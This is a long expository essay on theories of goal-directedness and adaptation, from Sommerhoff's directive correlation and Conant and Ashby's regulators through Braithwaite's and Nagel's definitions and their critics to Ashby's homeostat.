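If a burst within 20 metres of the plane is good enough, *a* − 2*e* only has to lie between −20 and 20. The instrument then has to measure the speed to within 2 metres a second, because each metre a second of error shifts the aim by 10 metres.

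The wider the range of variation a system can handle, the higher its degree of directive correlation. If one gun's aiming instrument can handle target speeds from 100 to 200 metres a second and another's can handle 50 to 300, the second gun's aim has the higher degree. These ranges are easy to compare because both concern speed, but the definition supplies no common scale for comparing a gun that handles many speeds at one height with one that handles many heights at one speed. To say how goal-directed a system is, one must first decide which variations count.

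The timing of the variation also matters. Suppose the plane is flying at 150 metres a second and starts accelerating at 10 metres per second squared just as the gun fires. In five seconds it travels an extra 125 metres, and the shell bursts behind it. The gun's aim is directively correlated with the plane's position only for differences in speed that arise before the measurement. A homing missile could respond to changes during its own flight, so it has directive correlation for coenetic variables to which the gun cannot respond.

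The definition leaves the choice of outcome to the observer. When the gun hits the plane, wreckage also falls on the fields below. Both results require the gun's aim to match the plane, so the aim is directively correlated with respect to both. Directive correlation can show that the aim is no accident, but not which result is the goal.

### Why action and circumstances must be able to vary independently

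If someone pushes down one end of a seesaw, the other end rises by the same amount, so the average height of the two ends stays the same. A common cause makes two things vary together, and the result is steady. Yet nobody would say that one end rises in order to keep the average constant, because a rigid plank cannot move any other way.

Sommerhoff excluded such cases by also requiring the variables *a* and *e* to be "mutually orthogonal", which means that nothing in the basic description of the system ties them together. Random combinations of the two must be conceivable as starting states, and a mechanism must bring about the match. The gun meets this condition because, if the cable between the instrument and the gun were cut, the gun could point at the 1,000-metre mark while the plane was heading for the 2,000-metre mark. The condition was also meant to exclude pendulums, because the laws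 of mechanics tie a pendulum's restoring force to its displacement.

One of Ashby's exercises gives a simple example of the condition. The back of a car skids to the left or the right, and the driver can turn the wheel either way. All four combinations are physically possible, but the car straightens only if the driver steers in the direction the tail is moving. The road does not determine which way the driver steers, so when drivers reliably steer correctly, something in them accounts for it.

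This condition depends on how we describe the system. A complete physical description of the gun with its cable attached rules out mismatched pairs, just as the plank does for the seesaw. To say that *a* and *e* could vary independently, we have to treat the cable as a mechanism that might have been absent and the laws of motion as fixed. This is reasonable for the gun, because cutting the cable leaves a gun and a plane, whereas cutting the plank destroys the seesaw. In an organism, where the same tissue may do many jobs, it can be harder to separate the mechanism from what should be held fixed.

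The independence condition also explains why directed behaviour looks surprising. Stern quotes a 1990 passage in which Sommerhoff traced people's wonder at living things to the improbability of what those things achieve. In the gun example, suppose that the plane's position at *t₂* and the point of aim are each equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 metres, with no connection between them. The chance that they fall within 20 metres of each other is about 4%. Three hits in a row would happen by luck about once in 16,000 attempts, but they are routine when the instrument is connected.

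Sommerhoff's definition depends on whether the match would have survived a change in the earlier conditions. This is a better test than improbability alone, since any exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach is improbable. Improbability also depends on which combinations one assumes were possible and how likely each was.

### Moments, lifetimes and generations

The definition does not specify how the coenetic variable exerts its influence, so the time between *t₀* and *t₁* can be a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Sommerhoff used this to bring several things biologists call adaptation under one formula and to sort them by time scale.

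Learning is adaptation that takes place over a longer period than the snake's strike. The cat in Edward Thorndike's box learns which movement opens the latch. The coenetic variable is the kind of latch the experimenter fitted before the trials, which affects both what the cat now does and what it has to open. If the experimenter had fitted a different latch, the cat would have learned a different movement and still got out.

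In evolution the influence passes through natural selection. Snowy winters over many generations favoured hares that turned white, and the same climate makes the ground white this winter. If the climate had been mild, the ground would have been brown and selection would have favoured brown hares. Experimenters cannot rerun the past, but they can compare populations in different climates. Many snowshoe hares in the mild coastal parts of the Pacific Northwest stay brown all winter.

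The same hare shows how one trait can involve two time scales with different limits. Snowshoe hares start to turn white as the days shorten. Within a single year, the season is the coenetic variable, since it influences both the moult and the arrival of snow. Responding to day length matches the coat well to the ground in July and January, but it cannot adjust for an early or late winter. Day length on a given date is the same in both, so when the snow comes late, a white hare sits on brown ground.

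The evolutionary kind of directive correlation does not fit easily with the idea that goal-directedness depends only on a system's present organisation. Two white hares could be physically identical even if one descended from thousands of generations that lived in snow and the other formed by chance. On Sommerhoff's definition, only the first hare's coat is adapted in the evolutionary sense, because only its coat would have been different if earlier winters had been different. Both hares would still respond to the shortening days in the same way. Sommerhoff's account of momentary action therefore depends much less on history than his account of inherited traits does.

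### Correct responses without correction

Directive correlation covers the snake's strike without stretching the meaning of feedback, because the frog's earlier position is enough to match the snake's aim to the frog. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses, as one would expect if the frog's earlier position is the coenetic variable.

In the 1943 paper's example, someone sets a machine to run into a lamp it cannot detect. Whether this counts as directive correlation depends on which system is considered. If the lamp had been elsewhere, the person would have set the machine on a different course, so the person and machine together are directively correlated with the lamp's position. The machine alone is not once the person has let go, because moving the lamp then has no effect on it.

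Ashby returned to the subject with the engineer Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which distinguishes regulation by error from regulation by cause. A cow's brain has a centre that increases the heat from its muscles and liver when its blood cools. This is regulation by error, because the blood has to cool first. But Conant and Ashby report that when ice-cold air blows past the animal, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first. This is regulation by cause, in which the skin senses the cold and the nervous system acts before there is any error to correct, with the feedback loop as a reserve.

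A heated room illustrates the difference. The room with a gain of 9 and a dial setting of 20° settled at 18° in freezing weather and at 19° when it was 10° outside. Suppose its heater is replaced with one that has no thermometer in the room, but measures the outdoor temperature *D* and supplies 20 − *D* degrees of heating. The new heater supplies 20 degrees in freezing weather and 10 on the milder day, so the room sits at exactly 20° both times. There is no feedback, since the room's temperature has no effect on the heater. But the heating and the weather are directively correlated, and the room stays closer to 20° than it did with the feedback heater.

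Conant and Ashby conclude that regulation by error is "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some variation must always remain. That holds for disturbances that the other kind of regulator can sense. Suppose somebody opens a window in freezing weather and half the heating is lost. The heater that reads only the outdoor temperature still supplies 20 degrees, loses 10, and the room drops to 10°. The feedback heater's gain falls from 9 to 4.5, and the room settles at about 16.4°. The feedback heater responds to the open window without a window sensor, because anything that cools the room also increases the error.

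Both heaters meet Sommerhoff's definition, provided the feedback heater's outcome is a band of temperatures and not exactly 20°. The feedback heater detects the weather through its effect on the room. Conant and Ashby accordingly treat error control as the special case of the general scheme in which the regulator gets its information about the disturbance through the thing it regulates. Negative feedback is therefore one way to produce directive correlation, and sensing a cause in advance is another.

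### Reception and later use

Within two years, journals with quite different readers had reviewed *Analytical Biology*. The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed it for *Nature* under the title *The Logic of Adaptation* (1951), and the journal *Philosophy* published a four-page review in October 1951. Ashby wrote about it for psychiatrists in a 1952 review that cited the 1943 paper alongside his own work. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, owned and annotated a copy.

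Ashby did the most to bring the idea into cybernetics. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he reproduced the diamond diagram and matched Sommerhoff's terms with his own, with the caveat "If I am not misinterpreting him". The coenetic variable became the disturbance, the response kept its name, and the later occurrence became the outcome. The environmental circumstances became Ashby's "table", a rule that gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. This last match is loose, because in the gun example the circumstances are the plane's position, which varies from one occasion to the next, while the rule that a shell aimed at twice that distance will hit never changes.

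In 1970, Conant and Ashby stated the idea more precisely by separating the events in the surroundings from the rule that turns events into outcomes. They call Sommerhoff's approach perhaps the most general one available and say that it has "withstood 20 years' scrutiny". Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The hunter is a good regulator if, for every value of these, the activity in the hunter's brain combines with the movements of bird and gun to produce a hit. In symbols, if a disturbance *d* leads to the regulator's action *ρ*(*d*) and to the surrounding events *φ*(*d*), and the rule *ψ* turns the pair into an outcome, then *ψ*(*ρ*(*d*), *φ*(*d*)) must belong to the set of good outcomes for every *d*.

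This version is simpler than Sommerhoff's and covers more cases, because it does not require the action to vary. A regulator that always does the same thing qualifies if that one action works in all the conditions it meets. An engineer may not mind, since a thick wall that keeps out every wind shelters a room well. But the omission is a serious flaw in a definition of purpose, because the wall does nothing differently when the wind changes.

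The philosopher Ernest Nagel adopted the idea of independent variables in his account of goal-directed systems. Sommerhoff's definition is also still used outside philosophy. Ramsden (2023) restates it as part of the theory of regulation in the textbook *Bioinformatics*.

Stern, a statistician, extended directive correlation to physics by replacing the action and the environment with the neutral terms "output" and "input". He points out that if *a* and *e* vary continuously, the pairs that satisfy *f*(*a*, *e*) = 0 form such a thin set that they have zero probability of occurring by chance, and that the laws of physics have the same exact form. His examples come from optics. When light passes from air into water, the sines of its angles on the two sides keep a fixed ratio, and in 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived this law from the principle that light takes the quickest path.

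Without Sommerhoff's independence condition, a ray of light entering water would count as bending in order to arrive sooner. The condition excludes the ray because, once the law of refraction is part of the description of the system, the angle in the water cannot vary independently of the angle in the air, so no mechanism has to match them. To count the ray as directed, one must treat the law itself as the mechanism, and the seesaw then qualifies for the same reason.

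## Plasticity, persistence and goals that are never reached

Sommerhoff's definition depends on how well an action fits its circumstances. Biologists had also noticed that animals try something else when the fit is poor. E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, treated this as the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour in a 1945 book, one chapter of which the Nature Institute reprinted as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018). An animal persists despite difficulties and reaches the same end by different means.

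The philosophers of science Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel turned observations like Russell's into definitions that don't mention ends. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates when something threatens the outcome. A falcon hunting a vole is plastic because it can reach the vole from wherever in the field it starts, and persistent because it changes course when the vole runs.

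### Braithwaite's range of conditions

Braithwaite first set out his analysis in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Teleological Explanation* (1947), and developed it in his book *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He begins with a system in some initial state. The chain of causes and effects that follows depends on that state and on the surroundings, which he calls the field conditions. Under some field conditions the chain ends in an event of a given type, Γ, such as the capture of a vole. Braithwaite calls the class of all such field conditions the variancy with respect to Γ. Behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if the variancy has more than one member.

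Suppose the vole can stay put, run left or run right, and the wind can be light or strong. That makes six sets of field conditions. If the falcon would catch the vole in five of them, the variancy has five members. A stone dropped from the same height hits the vole only if the vole stays put and the wind is light, so its variancy has one member and its fall is not plastic.

When we explain the falcon's dive by the capture, we are saying that present conditions fall within the variancy, so the causal chain already under way will end in a capture. Nothing in the future has to cause the dive. An observer can learn roughly how wide the variancy is by watching earlier dives, without knowing anything about the falcon's nervous system. Tugby notes in *Teleology* that Braithwaite's different starting points include quite different environments as well as different places in the same field.

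### Nagel's state variables

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel looked at the parts of the system. He later illustrated the idea with the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90% (Okasha 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). This condition is *G*. Several parts of the body affect *G*, and a variable describes the state of each. Nagel writes the state of the whole system as a list of the values of these variables.

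In this example, a person has 5 kilograms of blood, 4.5 of them water, and *G* is any water content between 89.5% and 90.5%. The figures below are invented and give litres above or below the usual flow.

| Situation | Water gained from outside | Extra water the kidneys remove | Water passing into muscles and skin | Water content of blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
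| A litre of water arrives and nothing else changes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 91.7% |
| The kidneys do most of the work | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 90.4% |
| The muscles and skin do most of the work | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 90.4% |
| Sweating removes half a litre and nothing else changes | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 88.9% |
| The muscles and skin give water back | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 89.8% |

Nagel calls a change a primary variation if, by itself, it would take the system out of *G*. Here the litre of water and the sweating are both primary variations. A system is "directively organized" with respect to *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the other variables change so that the system stays in *G* or heads back towards it. This compensation is Nagel's version of persistence, and the two ways of dealing with the litre of water illustrate plasticity.

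Nagel can add another variable for the surroundings, such as the heat of the day. He also requires that the variables be able to vary independently, a condition he took from Sommerhoff to exclude pendulums. The definition applies only to some range of primary variations, so directive organisation comes in degrees. A body that copes with one litre of water but not with three is less directively organised than one that copes with both.

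Unlike the 1943 paper's definition, this one does not specify what kind of mechanism produces the compensation. It also gave Nagel an account of biological function, in which the kidneys have the function of removing water because this contributes to *G*, and *G* is a goal because of how the variables behave. If the account works, a biologist who says that the kidneys act in order to keep the blood at 90% water could in principle say the same thing without any word for purpose.

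### The cat at the mousehole

Braithwaite's and Nagel's definitions describe systems that succeed. Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories. Taylor had already raised the problem of missing goals against Rosenblueth and Wiener in 1950. A homing missile may follow a decoy and never hit the ship. Scientists may search for a chemical element that does not exist, so there is no route to finding it, let alone several. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds the machine that repeatedly overshoots its target and never recovers, a case Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had themselves described.

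Kodaj (2023) argues in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* that a foetus killed in an accident was still developing for the sake of an end, although that end never existed. If a goal is defined by the outcomes a system reaches, there is no outcome to identify with such a goal.

Israel Scheffler raised the problem of unreached goals against Braithwaite in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. If the cat's behaviour must end in a capture to have capture as its goal, the cat was not trying to catch a mouse, which is absurd. Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could relax the requirement by saying that the cat would catch a mouse under many other field conditions, and that the actual ones happen to lie outside the variancy, the range of conditions under which the behaviour reaches its goal.

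The relaxed version leads to Scheffler's other difficulty, the difficulty of multiple goals. Many possible field conditions also include a bowl of cream within the cat's reach, and under those the same crouching cat gets the cream. So the variancy with respect to cream has many members too, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the mouse. Tugby points out that this is more than a lack of information. Parents who sleep through a baby's crying may never learn whether it wanted milk, play or a cuddle. But if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three, there may be no fact about which one it wanted.

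Experiments can remove some of the uncertainty. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in a lake during the day. Their movement keeps the light around them fairly constant and probably also keeps them away from predators. An experimenter can separate the two outcomes with artificial lamps and find that the plankton follow the light.

Something similar works for the cat. If the smell of mice brought it to this hole, it would have gone to another hole if the smell had come from there, whereas cream had no influence on where it crouched. This is close to Sommerhoff's idea that some earlier condition must shape the action. This approach favours the mouse over the cream as the goal, but it requires looking at what caused the behaviour as well as what it would lead to. It also doesn't separate outcomes that always occur together, such as catching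 the mouse and ending its life.

### If a mouse had appeared

Andrew Woodfield did not hold a system-property account, but he observed in *Teleology* (1976) that its defenders would do better to define goals by what a system would do than by what it has done. On the simplest version, a cat's crouching aims at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared. The cat must also do so persistently, for instance by chasing the mouse if it runs. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened in other circumstances counterfactuals. Nagel used them too when he said that the kidneys, muscles and skin would have acted differently had the blood held more or less water.

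In Tugby's counterexample, the owner offers the cat some salmon just as the mouse appears. The cat prefers salmon and forgets the mouse. The counterfactual is then false, yet until that moment the cat was waiting for a mouse. Nissen had raised similar cases against Nagel in 1981, in which people have a goal but would not persist in pursuing it. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how forbidding the lock looks, and another wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at once.

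Douglas Ehring's 1984 example raises a different problem. A bird of prey aims, by assumption, to kill, but it regularly misses slightly, so it wounds its victims and hardly ever kills them. Its behaviour, actual and counterfactual, suggests that it aims to wound.

### The parallel with fragility

Tugby argues that these examples parallel those in a debate about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility that a thing can have without ever showing them. The obvious analysis is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. In the 1990s the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. In the salmon and lock examples, the event that should reveal the goal likewise removes it.

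David Lewis repaired the analysis by adding that the object must keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. Applied to the cat, this means that it would have caught the mouse if a mouse had appeared *and* the cat had kept certain physical and psychological properties. That deals with the salmon, but two other kinds of example remain:

- **Antidotes.** A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction without changing the uranium itself. Tugby's equivalent is a bird of prey that misses because its victims cast confusing shadows.
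- **Mimickers.** Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but whose sound when struck so annoys a neighbour that he tears it apart. The dish would break if struck all the same. The cat that would go for the cream is a similar case, since it behaves as if cream had been its goal all along.

Woodfield had suggested adding that no obstacles are present. But a complete list of obstacles would be endless, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts only to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. Requiring that the cat's goal not change uses the word "goal", which the analysis is supposed to explain. Requiring ideal conditions is also circular, though less obviously, because one has to know the goal to know which conditions are ideal for it.

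These objections are less serious for Nagel's definition than for the simple counterfactual, because Nagel required compensation only within some range of variations. If a biologist specifies in physical terms which mice, distances and distractions the range includes, a sudden offer of salmon can fall outside it, just as a flood of water can exceed what the kidneys can handle. The biologist then has to justify the choice of range.

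David Manley and Ryan Wasserman make a similar proposal about dispositions. They say that a thing has a disposition if it would show that disposition in a suitable proportion of cases, so one unlucky case does not matter. Tugby calls the proposal promising but notes that it, too, faces the objection that it is insubstantial.

Ehring's bird is harder to handle this way, because it nearly always wounds its prey. A defender of Nagel could ask how anyone knows that it aims to kill. If it keeps attacking a wounded animal, its persistence is evidence that wounding was not the goal. If it always stops after wounding, nothing in its behaviour suggests that it aimed to kill. The example then works only for someone who already thinks that something besides behaviour, such as hunger or desire, determines the goal.

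Tugby also asks what makes the counterfactuals true. He uses Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. It seems natural to say that the dog would leave if the door opened *because* it is trying to get out. If so, the goal explains the counterfactual and cannot consist in it. The worry is less serious for a thermostat, since the metal strip and the switch explain what it would do on a colder night. Nagel would have to say that nerves and muscles likewise explain what the dog would do, but no biologist can yet describe them well enough to show this. Tugby allows that such an answer may exist.

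### Goals as powers

After the counterfactual analyses ran into trouble, some philosophers concluded that dispositions are real, irreducible features of things, which they call powers. A power is by its nature for something, even if that thing never happens. Salt, for example, has the power to dissolve even if it never does. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a plastic and persistent power of complex systems. On this view, an animal can have the goal of catching prey even when the hunt fails, and counterfactuals about its behavior are symptoms of that goal rather than what constitutes it.

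Tugby acknowledges that it is unclear how something could have a power to reach an impossible goal, and that nearly every power may count as goal-directed if a low degree of plasticity is enough. Kodaj makes the second objection to powers theories in general. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it does not strive to repel them or do so for the sake of anything.

It is also unclear whether powers solve the problem of the cat. While it crouches, a healthy cat has both the power to catch mice and the power to reach a bowl of cream. A powers theorist must therefore explain why crouching exercises only the first, which is the same question Scheffler raised.

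### Goals represented inside the system

In 1979, Frederick Adams argued instead that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and that this representation determines the goal even when the system fails. The position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, so if the dial is set to 20° and the furnace is broken, the goal is still 20°. On this account, a missile could also have a target that does not exist.

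Critics doubt that a thermostat literally represents anything. Woodfield thought that we describe it this way by analogy with minds. Tugby added that the ability to represent something that does not exist is usually regarded as a mark of the mental. If so, Adams has explained goals by something at least as hard to explain mechanically. Ehring argued that Adams's account is circular.

The heated room with a loop gain of 9 shows how little the dial contributes by itself. The dial is set to 20°, but the room settles a degree or two lower, depending on the weather. If the dial represents whatever temperature the system would hold, the goal changes with the weather. If it represents 20° because of the number on it, the goal depends on whoever printed the number. The best answer is that 20° is the temperature at which the error is zero and the heater stops, which is a fact about how the heater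 works whether or not anyone calls the dial a representation. Watt's governor has no dial, and its target speed depends on the length of its arms and the adjustment of the linkage.

The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed something similar for organisms. On his account, as Okasha describes it, a process is goal-directed if an evolved programme, mainly in the organism's DNA, guides it and encodes its goal. A salmon swimming home follows such a programme, which exists before the journey begins, even if a bear eats the salmon on the way.

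Nagel objected that observers recognise goal-directed behaviour without seeing any programme. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise something is separate from what makes it what it is. Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex is a bigger problem for Mayr. A programme controls the reflex, but Nagel thought it was not goal-directed because it lacks persistence (Suppes, 2012, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*). If someone holds the leg down, the reflex has no other way to lift it.

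## Adaptation by random rewiring: Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) is about learned behaviour. Ashby left out reflexes such as the knee-jerk because he thought natural selection already explained them, since animals whose inborn reactions did not suit their surroundings died out. Learned behaviour cannot be explained in this way. To explain it, he proposed a machine that changes its own wiring at random until it becomes stable.

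### The kitten and the fire

A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, or crouch and stalk it. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby assumed that the kitten's brain is a machine, in which every change has a physical cause. He wanted to know why the changes during learning usually improve behaviour, when a change in a machine can just as easily make it behave worse.

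Ashby saw that a nerve cell's activity is correct only in combination with what the other cells and the surroundings are doing. When an engine driver sees a red light, nerve cells with no information about trains or signals make his arm close the throttle. If he moves to the other side of the cab, the same arm movement opens it. A designer who wanted to build a brain could not write down the correct properties of each part in advance, so Ashby asked what sort of machine could coordinate itself.

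Ashby uses *essential variables* to mean the few quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, that must stay within limits for an animal to survive. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. A *field* is the set of paths that a system would follow, one from each possible starting state. The field of a river's surface, for example, would show where a cork drifts from every point. A *step-function* is a quantity that stays constant until the system reaches a critical state and then jumps to another value, as a fuse's resistance does when the fuse blows. Each jump gives the rest of the system a new field, so the same starting state may now lead somewhere else.

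If the critical states lie just inside the limits of the essential variables, a field that carries the system towards those limits triggers a jump, which replaces the field. If the new field also leads outwards, another jump follows. The process stops when a field happens to keep the system away from the critical states, because nothing then triggers a jump. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. He compared the process to natural selection, where successful forms replace unsuccessful ones because dead organisms cannot breed.

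Stated this way, the principle is close to a truism. It guarantees that a stable field will last once it appears, but not that one will appear soon.

### Four magnets and 390,625 wirings

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test the reasoning. He completed it in March 1948, as Battle recounts in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (2015). Its parts are quite ordinary, though Strehl, in a 1955 book about robots, thought it the most remarkable and most inexplicable machine anyone had built.

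The homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water that has an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the wire depends on the magnet's angle. A valve turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to how far the magnet has swung from its central position. The current flows through coils in all four units, including the one it came from, and the coils push on the magnets. Before the current reaches each coil, one control sets the direction of the push and another sets its strength.

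An operator can set these controls by hand or leave them to a uniselector, a rotary switch whose 25 positions each give a different combination of directions and strengths. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 possible wirings. When a unit's magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the unit's switch advances one position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

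| Ashby's term | In the homeostat | In an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variable | the angle of each magnet, with limits at about 45° | body temperature, blood sugar |
| Step-function | the position of each rotary switch | some lasting change in the nervous system |
| Field | how the four magnets move from every combination of angles, under one wiring | how the animal and its surroundings affect each other, under one set of habits |

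If *xᵢ* is the angle of magnet *i*, its motion follows the equation

*ẍᵢ* = *h*(*aᵢ₁x₁* + *aᵢ₂x₂* + *aᵢ₃x₃* + *aᵢ₄x₄*) − *jẋᵢ*

where *ẋᵢ* is the magnet's speed and *ẍᵢ* its acceleration. Each *a* gives the direction and strength of one unit's push on another, so *a₁₂* is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and *a₁₁* is the effect of unit 1 on itself. There are sixteen of these numbers, and the switches change them. The constant *h* converts the pushes into acceleration. The last term is friction, which grows with speed and always opposes the motion.

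If friction is strong and the magnets are light, speed follows the push almost at once. With a suitable unit of time, the equation then shrinks to

*ẋᵢ* = *aᵢ₁x₁* + *aᵢ₂x₂* + *aᵢ₃x₃* + *aᵢ₄x₄*.

For a single unit connected only to itself, this is *ẋ* = *ax*, so the unit is stable when *a* is negative and runs away when *a* is positive. If *a* is −1 and somebody pushes the magnet to 10°, it drops back to 3.7° after one unit of time and to 1.4° after two. After the same push with *a* at +1, the magnet goes to 27° after one unit of time and passes 45° halfway through the next.

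In one such run that Ashby recorded, the operator pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the unit's connection to itself, which made *a* positive. The magnet ran away, the relay closed and the switch stepped once. The new setting happened to make *a* negative again, and the magnet came back. When the operator reversed the connection a second time, the switch went through three settings that left the unit unstable. The fourth made it stable, as a further push confirmed. The switch stopped there only because the magnet had returned and the relay had opened.

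### Reversed connections, a glass fibre and a trainer

With two units, the switch can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the machine. Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the switch. The machine was stable until he reversed the effect he controlled. Both magnets then swung away from their central positions, and the switch in unit 1 stepped to a new setting. That setting reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which made the machine stable again.

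One reversal corrects the other because the pair's stability depends on the product of the two magnets' effects on each other. Suppose that each magnet, left to itself, returns to the centre with an *a* of −1. Let *c* be the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and *d* the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. The pair is stable whenever *c* × *d* is less than 1. If *c* is −2 and *d* is 2, the product is −4, and any deviation eventually leads to a push against it. If the operator changes *d* to −2, the product is 4, and each magnet drives the other further out. The switch cannot change *d*, but it can make *c* positive, which makes the product negative again. Weakening *c* until the product falls below 1 would also work.

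Ashby compared this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to learn to take the left one. He also used it to explain some surgical experiments. In 1915 Marina reported cutting two of the muscles that move a monkey's eye and reattaching them crosswise, so that the muscle that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that muscles are part of the cerebral cortex's environment, so the cortex can compensate for a reversed muscle as it does for a reversed lever. He admitted that this explanation needs the extra assumption that a failure of the eyes to move together disturbs the brain enough to trigger changes in it.

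In another test Ashby added a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. He joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. Three units that had been stable became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, because the new wiring was stable only with the fibre. An ultrastable machine adjusts to whatever conditions are present, including ones nobody has noticed, whereas a designer who adjusts a machine part by part has to know about each of them beforehand.

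Ashby also trained the homeostat by punishment. When he pushed magnet 1 down, magnet 2 had to move the opposite way, and if it did not, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. On the first two trials, magnet 2 moved the wrong way, so each time he forced magnet 3 over, and the switches stepped. On the next three trials, magnet 2 moved the right way. Punishment worked as another kind of instability. Ashby's rule had made him part of the loop, so any wiring that gave the forbidden response also drove a magnet out of bounds.

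Two more runs come closer to ordinary learning. In one, Ashby kept reversing a connection, so that the machine had to cope with two environments in turn. The switches stopped only at a setting that was stable in both. In the other, he repeatedly disturbed unit 2 by moving unit 1. The switch in unit 2 kept stepping until it reached a setting that passed on too little of the disturbance to matter. An observer would have seen the response to a repeated stimulus fade, as an animal's does when it gets used to a noise.

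These runs prove that a machine can behave in this way, but Ashby also wanted to prove that animals do. He argued that if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later, in the same conditions, regularly in another, some quantity inside it must have stayed constant, changed and then stayed constant again. That is a reasonable argument for step-functions, although Ashby conceded that direct evidence of them in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking". The argument does not show that the changes are random. To conclude that, he had to assume that animals learn by pure trial and error, in which each attempt is no better than the last, only different. A kitten whose second approach to the fire is more cautious than its first does not fit this assumption.

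### A slow loop around a fast one

The homeostat has two feedback loops. In the fast one, the magnets push on each other through the coils, which returns them to the centre after a disturbance if the wiring is good. In the slow one, a magnet that goes out of bounds makes its switch step, which changes how the fast loop works. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, quotes the definition from the second edition of Ashby's book, where the second feedback works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed".

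Ashby explained the difference by comparing an ordinary automatic pilot with an ultrastable one. Both keep an aeroplane level if they are connected properly to the ailerons, the flaps that make it roll. If the ordinary pilot is connected the wrong way round, it increases any small roll until the plane crashes. The ultrastable pilot also makes the roll worse at first, but once the roll passes a limit, the pilot's connections keep changing until the plane levels out. This answers part of Perry's objection to the thermostat, that nothing in it changes when it fails.

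The slow loop has to be slow because it takes time to tell whether a new wiring works. If the switch moved every tenth of a second, it would leave a good setting before the magnet had time to come back. If it waited too long, a bad setting could do serious damage. Ashby thought that animals face the same problem, sometimes giving up on a good method too early and sometimes persisting with a useless one. William Powers later included a slow process of random change, which he called reorganisation, in his theory of behaviour.

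The arrangement also reduces what a designer has to specify. By Ashby's count, a designer must correctly adjust at least 1,000 quantities to make an ordinary linear system of 1,000 variables stable. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six general rules, for example that it must have step-functions and that these must change before the essential variables reach their limits. He thought that genes, though too few to specify every connection in a brain, could specify rules of this kind.

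### Does the homeostat seek a goal?

The homeostat contains no description of a good wiring. Its settings came from a table of random numbers, and its relay reacts only when a magnet swings too far, regardless of which setting would bring it back. The limit of about 45°, which Ashby chose when he built the machine, determines the outcome.

Ashby showed how much depends on the limits with an imaginary ultrastable system that changes its wiring whenever a certain signal leaves the range from 0 to 10. The signal comes from a sensor that measures a quantity *A* in the surroundings. If the sensor sends 5*A* − 20, the signal stays in range only when *A* is between 4 and 6, so the system will end up with a wiring that holds *A* near 5. If someone changes the sensor so that it sends 5*A* + 5, the same system will hold *A* near 0. Someone can therefore change the system's goal by changing the sensor,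 without touching the wiring. Ashby suggested that sex hormones might work similarly, with a simple change in one quantity redirecting a very complicated nervous system.

Ashby was willing to say that such a system seeks a goal. Krippendorff's definition, given in the Principia Cybernetica Web entry *Homeostat*, also allows that the values the machine maintains may count as a "goal or ideal". There is a good case for this, since the homeostat is both persistent and plastic. It compensates for pushes and even for reversals of its own connections, and many different wirings produce the same result. It also handles Scheffler's problem of goals that a system never reaches. If none of the 390,625 wirings were stable, the switches would keep stepping, and the position of the relay contacts would still determine what counted as success.

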